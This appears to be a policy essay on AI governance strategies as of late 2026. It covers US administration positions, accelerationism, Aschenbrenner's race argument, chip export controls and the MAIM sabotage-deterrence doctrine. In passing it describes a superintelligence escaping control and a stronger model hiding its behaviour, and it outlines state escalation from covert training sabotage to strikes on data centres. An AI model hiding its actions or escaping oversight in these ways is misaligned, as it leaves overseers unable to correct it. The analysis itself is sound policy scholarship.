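Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 prompted the administration to state its position plainly. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft sided with Amodei. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were stirring up fear of things that would never happen, according to ifeng's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”* (2026).

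NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* also reports Trump's claim that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and that more guardrails would mainly benefit China. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. This is very different from leaving safety to markets. A president who can threaten companies with prosecution at his own discretion is a central controller, and e/acc's warning about corruption at the top of a hierarchy applies to him as much as to any regulator.

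Vance was more careful than Trump. In the remarks that ifeng quotes, he accepted that AI has risks and said the government should regulate it intelligently and thoughtfully, but he found it odd that the leading companies were begging for regulation. Sunil (2026) reports in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* that he compared their request to a "Trojan horse" and told Americans not to be scared. Vance could more easily change his mind about regulation than Trump, because he mostly distrusted the people warning about the danger, while Trump denied the danger itself.

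Other senior Republicans also prioritized staying ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they create. Both said the United States must keep its lead.

On 29 September, the day six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, Trump ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that the country stays ahead.

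On 3 December members of the task force met the Accord's signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of this limits how fast they may build. Trump has accepted some supervision by the companies themselves since September, but the day after the meeting iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported that he still didn't share the fears about AI and still held that nobody could slow its development.

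### Premature, captured or safer

Accelerationists often conflate three claims: that regulation is premature, that it entrenches large firms, and that faster development is safer. Any of them could be true while the others are false, and they support different policies.

People who call regulation premature mean that officials don't yet know enough to write good rules. This is plausible, since the technology changes every few months and early rules may well address the wrong problem. But this is a claim about timing, so they should be able to say what officials would need to know before regulating. It is also a reason to collect information now, so people with no other objection to regulation have little reason to oppose embedded evaluators.

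Another complaint is that regulation favours large firms. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Rules can indeed favour large firms, since a safety test that costs ten million dollars is a nuisance to a company with billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business. But a rule that applies only to the largest training runs would not affect most start-ups, so the complaint is a better argument against badly designed rules than against regulation in general. It also has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, because self-interested companies can be right about a risk.

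Trump's version contradicts Sacks's, in which the rules protect the leading companies from competition. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and rules that bankrupt those companies can't also protect them.

The claim that faster development is safer is the boldest and has the least evidence behind it. Capable models can help defenders find flaws in software, and wide use reveals faults in the models themselves, but companies could learn from that use without hurrying to build the next model. A developer that replaces its model every six months instead of every twelve gives users half as long to find what is wrong with each. More users would help find common faults, but not those that appear only after long use or only in more capable systems. Neither Andreessen nor the e/acc founders offer any measurement showing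 that safety improves faster than capability when development speeds up.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Trial and error works when people survive the error, notice it and have time to fix it. People made aircraft and medicines safer largely by studying failures. If a superintelligence escaped its developers' control and disempowered humanity, nobody could study that failure, and the history of earlier technologies has no comparable case to learn from.

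Accelerationists can answer that smaller failures will come before a fatal one. Andreessen believes that change happens only at the margin, which would mean that weaker systems fail visibly before stronger ones become dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this view, since agents did something alarming while people could still respond. But the argument also requires that the failures of weak models resemble those of strong ones, which they might not if a stronger model could hide what it was doing. Developers also need time between one model and the next, and automated research may shorten that time.

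Sacks offers a different safeguard, the fear of being sued. He told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" for a damaging cyberattack, and that they could slow down without anyone's permission. Liability probably discourages moderate harms, but it is weak against the largest ones because a company can't lose more than it owns. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the developer, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent one a hundred times worse. A company that slows down alone also risks losing its customers to one that doesn't.

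Another reply is that caution can also do irreversible harm. Andreessen thinks the precautionary principle, the idea of holding back a technology until it is known to be safe, kept the world from building enough nuclear power, and he calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. People who die for lack of a cure cannot be brought back either. But a society that has been too cautious still exists and can change its policy, as countries that return to nuclear power have done.

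The best reply is that central control is dangerous too. A government strong enough to stop everyone else from building AI might keep the technology for itself, and a tyranny equipped with superintelligence could be as permanent as extinction. How much this supports acceleration depends on whether many developers' powerful AI systems would hold one another in check. If they would, spreading the technology protects against both tyranny and accidents, but if one badly made system could overwhelm all the others, each additional developer adds to the risk of a fatal mistake.

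## Win: keep the democracies ahead of China

People who want to win are in as much of a hurry as the accelerationists, but they don't trust markets to decide who gets superintelligence. They fear that a dictatorship with it would never lose power, so they want the democracies to build it first, with their governments' help. Some also want a lead for safety, because a country far enough ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

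### From trend lines to a government project

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) estimates that the compute behind leading models grew about threefold a year and that better algorithms contributed another threefold gain each year. These gains multiply, as *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) explains, to about tenfold a year and 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner adds "unhobbling", the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. He argues that another jump of that size by 2027 would bring AGI, which would automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion".

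He turns to China in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

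Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the United States to win automatically. China can make chips that are less efficient but good enough, and in a decade it added roughly as much power capacity as the whole United States has. It could also steal what it lacks. He thinks American algorithms may soon be worth as much as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but that someone could explain the essentials in a one-hour call. A thief who took the trained model itself could start automating research at once.

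His plan therefore depends on secure laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says the likely opponents are espionage organisations with 1,000 or more staff, which can combine hacking, recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware over several years. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of the problem, says a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5, the top level on RAND's security scale, to withstand a capable rival with its own AI project. Aschenbrenner doesn't believe a start-up can handle superintelligence, and he expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

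Any step in this chain could fail. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *Lawfare* that the essay's case for imminent AGI depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of four steps (AGI arriving soon, the intelligence explosion, the military edge and a serious Chinese challenge), assuming the earlier steps hold, the whole chain has a probability of about 24%. That is more than enough to justify guarding the laboratories, which would be sensible even if AI were merely valuable. It is weaker support for a race, because racing makes some of the dangers worse.

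### How the dated forecasts have done

Aschenbrenner wrote that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. METR's time horizons suggest that he was largely right about programming, but he was less accurate about work that calls for judgment. The forecast was also vague enough that he could have claimed success on weaker evidence.

The prediction of AGI by 2027 has a year left. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence for it, and Naam's figures for real work at Google and OpenAI are evidence against it.

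He also predicted that within 12 to 24 months, American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party. That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can hardly check whether he was right, because a laboratory may not notice a theft, and one that did would have reasons to keep quiet.

His forecast of a government project looks doubtful. The Trump administration now talks about superintelligence constantly, but its task force coordinates federal efforts and the White House Accord is voluntary, so the frontier companies remain private and control their own research. Producing the project he described by the end of 2028 would require a sharp change of policy.

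Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that Aschenbrenner is an AI investor. He therefore has a financial interest in people believing that AI will soon be enormously powerful, though this doesn't make his trend lines wrong.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made its top recommendation a government "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description is closer to what most authors call superintelligence.

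The commission stressed partnerships between government and business and wanted the Pentagon to give the work national priority, but it offered no specific investment plan. The original Manhattan Project built its bomb in secret, in government facilities and under military command. A programme that pays private AI companies to go faster would resemble it mainly in urgency. The commission also didn't set out what the winner should do after acquiring the technology, whereas Aschenbrenner has a plan for that.

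President Trump used the same analogy a year later for a different kind of programme in Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). IFP's *picking the right challenges for genesis mission* describes the programme as an Energy Department initiative to build a platform of data and AI tools for research, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. This does not require the government to build AGI or take over a company that is trying to.

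In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities from more than 15 agencies. Partners added over $800 million, partly in computing credits and access to AI models (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). For scale, $5 billion is about twice what Nvidia earned in one quarter of 2026 from selling older AI chips to China. Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, called the mission "a massive project" and said it needed "a lot more" money (FedScoop, 2026).

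The Genesis Mission may well be a good way to spend money on science, and it could help the United States if the rivalry with China turns out to be long, as RAND expects. But it does little to address Aschenbrenner's concerns, because it neither secures the frontier laboratories nor gives the government control of them.

### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the deal.

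Aschenbrenner imagines a similar ending. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. It would be hard for China to trust a promise from a country that no longer needed its consent. A promise from Amodei's coalition would be easier to trust, because several governments would be harder to talk into breaking it than one. But the coalition depends on America's allies wanting to stay in it, and the Trump administration's stated goal of American dominance gives them little reason to feel like partners.

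In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies should be allowed to use AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but must not use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He also argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

### Spending the lead on safety

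In the buffer argument, if the democracies lead by L months and spend s of them on safety, they are still ahead by L − s months. They also need to keep a margin of m months in case they have misjudged their rival, so they can spend at most L − m months on safety.

Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make it more certain that the AI is safe. If the United States had a two-year lead, it would still be eighteen months ahead after the delay, but with a two-month lead it would be four months behind. This is why he thinks a race with a comfortable leader is safer than a close one, and the argument is good if the leader really would stop.

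But he also thinks a lead of a few months could decide everything. If so, the margin m has to be large, and the free world might lose during any month it spends on safety. He dismisses an early treaty with China because both sides would be too tempted to break it and race ahead. A president considering a six-month delay would be similarly tempted to race ahead, and would also fear that China was closer than it seemed.

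It is also unclear who would decide to slow down. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of the next one and a year ahead of the best Chinese company. The country could then pause for up to twelve months without losing its lead, but the company could pause for only two. If it paused for six, another American company would overtake it and might not pause at all. The companies would have to slow down together, through an agreement or on government orders. Amodei recognises this and suggests that democracies handle the race among their own companies through shared laws and industry standards. The United States has no such law, and Trump has rejected the slowdown that Amodei later proposed.

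Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining shows that a company can delay briefly on its own, but that is only about a quarter of the delay in Aschenbrenner's example. In his plan the government runs the project by then, so officials could order the rest, but he doesn't say who would decide or what test they would apply. The president would presumably have the last word, and one as set on winning as Trump would probably want to keep the lead rather than use it for a delay.

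The timing is just as difficult. If AI compresses a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, a government that takes a month to decide will act after what used to be ten months of progress. It would have to act on ambiguous warnings, before anyone had built the system it feared. It would also need to know the size of its lead, which an undetected theft could have erased.

A rule agreed in advance would help with most of this. Without one, a longer lead makes caution possible but doesn't make it likely. Congress could, for instance, require every frontier company to pause for a fixed period after a specified safety failure, unless intelligence agencies judged the lead to be below a certain length. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission proposes anything like this.

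### How export controls are meant to create the lead

Export controls are meant to leave Chinese laboratories with fewer advanced chips, so that they can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of the ones they have. Without foreign chipmaking machines, Chinese factories also struggle to make substitutes.

Aschenbrenner praised the controls, but his figures suggest that they can't achieve much by making chips more expensive. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. If China's manufacturing costs were three times as high, a data centre would cost at most about a quarter more, all else being equal, which China could easily afford. The controls therefore have to limit how many good chips China can get at any price. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable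 chance of making such chips at scale within a few years.

### A policy that keeps changing

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allies could buy without limit, China and other countries under arms embargoes could expect a refusal, and every other country got a default allocation equal to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

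In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The conditions included independent testing, a 25% tariff on eligible chips and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers for use in the US (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company, accounted for 150,000 of them.

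None of these chips had shipped by then. A source told Reuters that Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). Some sales followed, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

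The H200 licences came from a different theory of how to win. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, the United States wins if the whole world, including China, depends on American chips. Aschenbrenner thinks it wins by having what China lacks, so by his reasoning the sales are a loss. A government that switches between these theories will have trouble building a lead that anyone can plan to use.

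### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China.

A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre abroad that will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, far too few to train a frontier model. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A company might therefore still rent small amounts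 of computing power from many unconnected sites, which would work poorly for training a large model but well enough for running agents.

The rule may also be vulnerable to a legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the department used to advise that its export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, and that the department had backed a bill to give it the missing authority.

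Smuggling is harder to measure. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer that is alleged to have helped get restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, write that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between a former Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. If the allegations are true, enforcement was very slow for a race in which months matter.

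### Did the controls teach China to do without?

A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that export controls help the industry they are supposed to hold back. In 1998 he voted to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He sees the same happening with chips. By his figures, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips.

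The growth is impressive if the figures are right, but the controls may not have caused most of it. Beijing held back the H200s even when Washington was willing to sell them, which suggests that it wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does. Unit counts are also a poor measure of computing power. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's chip was two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and that ratio may have changed since.

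It is hard to say how much of the American lead the controls have created. The large American share of AI computing power that Pilz and colleagues measured is consistent with the controls working, but American companies had also invested far more in AI. The controls probably did slow China down, since its companies went to a lot of trouble to get around them, but nobody can reliably say by how many months.

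### The chip bills before Congress

Congress may soon make the policy harder for a president to reverse. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that its leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for the last half century.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues described the ban in an earlier draft as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or inventory. Nvidia and other companies called this untested and possibly unworkable, but Nvidia has now told its foreign cloud customers to install its own tracking software. The Match Act would have American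 officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then apply US controls abroad.

Similar efforts have failed before. The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the previous year's defence act, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reported. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. This time the administration has worked with lawmakers on the text, though by mid-November it had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

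The Match Act probably matters most for a lasting lead. A ban on Blackwell chips becomes less important as Chinese chips improve, and how fast they improve depends partly on machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Lawmakers have softened the bill to let companies still service restricted machines in China with American permission. The Dutch and Japanese governments would bear much of the cost of an American lead, and they would have more reason to accept it if they had a say in how to use that lead.

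## Steer by deterrence: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The plans for an American victory treat China mainly as a competitor and a thief, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect it to commit sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they want to turn this readiness to attack into a system of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

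### The strategies they reject

Under what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the hands-off strategy, governments would require no tests for weapons capabilities, companies could sell chips to anyone, and developers would keep releasing advanced models openly. Its supporters think AI helps defenders more than attackers, but Hendrycks and his coauthors think the reverse is often true. Biological weapons are probably the clearest case, since designing a virus could take much less time than vaccinating a population against it.

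*Superintelligence Strategy* calls a voluntary moratorium implausible because armed forces want the very capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt. Without a way to check compliance, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. These objections are weaker against a treaty backed by force. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, recalls in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that Yudkowsky proposed such a treaty in 2023 and said its members should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Yudkowsky's position on enforcement is therefore quite close to MAIM.

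*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against pursuing a national monopoly on superintelligence because rivals would detect the attempt. Satellites would spot an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and China would act before finding out whether the United States would dominate it or lose control of the AI.

### How the threat would work

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike the AI-assisted research that companies do now. They think the first country to achieve it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Deterrence would work in four steps, each with its own conditions.

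1. A state learns that a rival is making a bid for AI dominance. It must be able to find the project and tell it apart from ordinary commercial AI, early enough to act.
2. The state fears the outcome. Its leaders must believe that the rival will either gain power over them or lose control of its AI.
3. The state threatens sabotage. It must be able to stop the project or set it back a long way, and it must be willing to risk retaliation.
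4. The rival holds back. It must believe the threat, have no quick way to protect itself, and prefer restraint to a wrecked project. It must also expect the other side to show restraint.

The fear of losing control matters because no promise can remove it. Even if the United States could convince China that it would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, which Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, China and America's own allies would still have to worry that the Americans could not control the technology.

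Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a state could escalate its attacks. It would begin with espionage, then turn to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a model's training so that the model performs poorly. If that failed, the state could launch an overt cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and his co-authors consider probably unnecessary, followed by hostilities unrelated to AI.

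They think these attacks would be hard to prevent. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off a lot of heat, and moving it underground would add years to construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will find themselves in this standoff anyway and recommends that they manage it well. It does not call for the United States to bomb Chinese data centres. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, seems to badly mix up the prediction and the recommendation.

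They could not tell whether the paper describes how states will behave or how they should. In the comments on their essay, a defender of the paper distinguished its prediction, that states can already cripple one another's AI projects and will have reason to do so, from its recommendation, that they should keep it that way.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Although the authors expect the standoff to arise by itself, they don't expect it to be safe without work, and they propose several measures.

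*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. It also recommends that they develop cyberattacks that can disable a dangerous project, which would make missiles less necessary, and that companies build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

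States also need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give them the leverage to demand inspections rather than rely on spies alone. Better verification technology could later do much of this work.

The oddest measure is for each country to avoid heavily protecting its own AI projects, because a rival might take the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. If spies can see what a laboratory is doing and hackers can disrupt it, a rival has less need for missiles. Aschenbrenner wants tight security, because his plan fails if China can get into the laboratories.

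Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to last for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. The original paper leaves open the possibility of a later intelligence recursion in a controlled setting, with extensive preparation and oversight, but not under the pressure of a race.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence doesn't work against terrorists because they have no data centres to attack, so the second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, companies would protect their models' trained parameters from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse, such as checking customers' identities before giving them expert help with viruses. China and the United States could both support much of this, because neither wants terrorists to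 have such help.

Nonproliferation conflicts somewhat with deterrence. Laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for a foreign intelligence service to watch and disrupt them. This may work while intelligence services are much better at hacking than criminals, but capable AI could narrow the gap.

The third part, competitiveness, would strengthen a country without a bid for dominance. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Chinese invasion could cut off the American supply, so *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building more chip factories in the United States. It also recommends that the armed forces adopt AI and secure their supply of drones, and it proposes legal rules for AI agents. Wildeford and Delaney endorse nonproliferation and competitiveness but reject much of the case for MAIM. These positions are consistent because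 chip factories and better safeguards would be useful even if sabotage deterred nobody.

### The nuclear comparison

The name MAIM is meant to recall mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. The two differ in four important ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state observes | Incoming missiles, usually with a clear origin | Data centres, chips and whatever spies learn about research |
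| Where the red line lies | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, above all fully automated AI research |
| When the response must come | After the attack has begun | Before the project succeeds, within months or perhaps only days |
| Whether the victim can recover | Society may not, but surviving weapons can still retaliate | A developer can rebuild or restart from a saved version of its model |

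In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that a first strike could not disarm the other, whereas under MAIM each side keeps a first strike ready and threatens to use it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but don't think it damages their case. They say they used the comparison with MAD to explain the idea, and that MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. This answers critics who fault MAIM simply for lacking the features of MAD. But the new comparison has its own problem, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, while China and the United States can.

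Wildeford and Delaney object that a state might not know who had attacked it, especially if the attacker was a swarm of AI agents. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply to this objection. They say attribution doesn't matter, because a government that expects someone to ruin its project has a reason to hold back, whoever the attacker might be. They are right about this, but they also want to use early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack does this poorly, because the victim may not know whose line it crossed or may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault.

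### Seeing the danger in time

The most detailed criticism is about whether states could watch each other closely enough for deterrence to work. Much of it comes from Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Arnold thinks chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and is much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them.

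A state could see a threat where there is none, or miss a real one. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. The United States might also miss a new kind of model that gave China a real breakthrough. Since missing a breakthrough could be fatal, each side would be tempted to act on weak evidence and would know that the other was too. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

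Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would misread one another even without MAIM, and would be more likely to overreact if they had not agreed on escalation ladders or inspections. This is a fair defence of those measures, but a public doctrine that makes sabotage a legitimate response could also make a nervous government quicker to use it. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

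Abecassis argues that the plan for inspections is circular. States would threaten sabotage to gain access to a rival's projects, but they need that access to know when a threat is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with the espionage that intelligence agencies already conduct and use it to bargain for better access. This avoids the circularity as long as laboratories remain easy to spy on, but it would not help much against a state that had already hidden its most important project.

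### Drawing a red line

Critics also doubt that there is a clear point at which to attack. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does have a red line, which a state crosses when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without people. They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

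Vague threats can deter, but they work best when the forbidden act is unusual, like an attack on a power grid. AI companies automate a little more of their research every month, so a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when the research no longer needed people, and an American company might sincerely deny that it had reached that point.

Abecassis also notes that an intelligence recursion might be over before a rival could recognise it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. They add that states could agree on earlier red lines if the time turned out to be shorter.

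Abecassis also wants earlier lines, and suggests drawing them at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are easier to monitor. States would then have to give up some ordinary uses of AI. He intends such a regime to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, which would bring MAIM close to the moratorium that its inventors reject.

### Whether sabotage would work

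Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training closely and can restore a version of the model saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. The sample of games is small, and the players had to guess how well the attacks would work.

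The RAND critics doubt the threat at the top of the ladder. In Mazarr's summary, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier development is concentrated and would take a long time to protect. For now, Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument, because a saboteur might only need to disable the few clusters big enough for the leading project, and do so again after repairs, rather than destroy a country's whole AI industry.

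A state that can sabotage a rival's AI project may still be afraid to do so. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would therefore risk nuclear war by attacking an American project, and it might prefer the risks of American superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this ambiguous threat as a model for MAIM, but it could also deter China from carrying MAIM out.

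A missile attack would be even riskier. Delaney notes that the United States seemingly couldn't know that a Chinese long-range missile was non-nuclear, so it might mistake a strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja have no full answer to this. Covert sabotage avoids much of the risk, but it is also the easiest kind of attack for a determined developer to recover from.

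### Whether the rival would hold back

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a believable threat might not deter anyone, because a state has little to lose by continuing its AI programme. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys.

Suppose that a state gains V if it reaches superintelligence first, and that sabotage has a probability p of stopping it. If sabotage succeeds, the state is worse off by C than if it had held back. Ignoring any cost of sabotage that fails, it does better by racing whenever

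(1 − p)V > pC

If V is ten times C, sabotage must have more than a 91% chance of success to deter the race. If C is close to zero, as Rehman and colleagues in effect claim, sabotage must be certain to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM a rival has to avoid only especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and can carry on with other AI work. That makes C larger, because a state that races risks attacks on profitable AI projects it could otherwise have kept. They also say that protecting a project would use resources, and that a rival that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions, so others could justify stronger action.

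Much of this is persuasive, but deterrence remains fragile if leaders believe that winning would bring permanent dominance. V is then enormous, so the threatened damage must be enormous too. Abecassis thinks this would push states from sabotaging AI projects towards attacking other targets. Restraint also becomes less attractive if the other side is racing in secret. The formula assumes that restraint is safe, but its safety depends on how well a state can check what its rival is doing.

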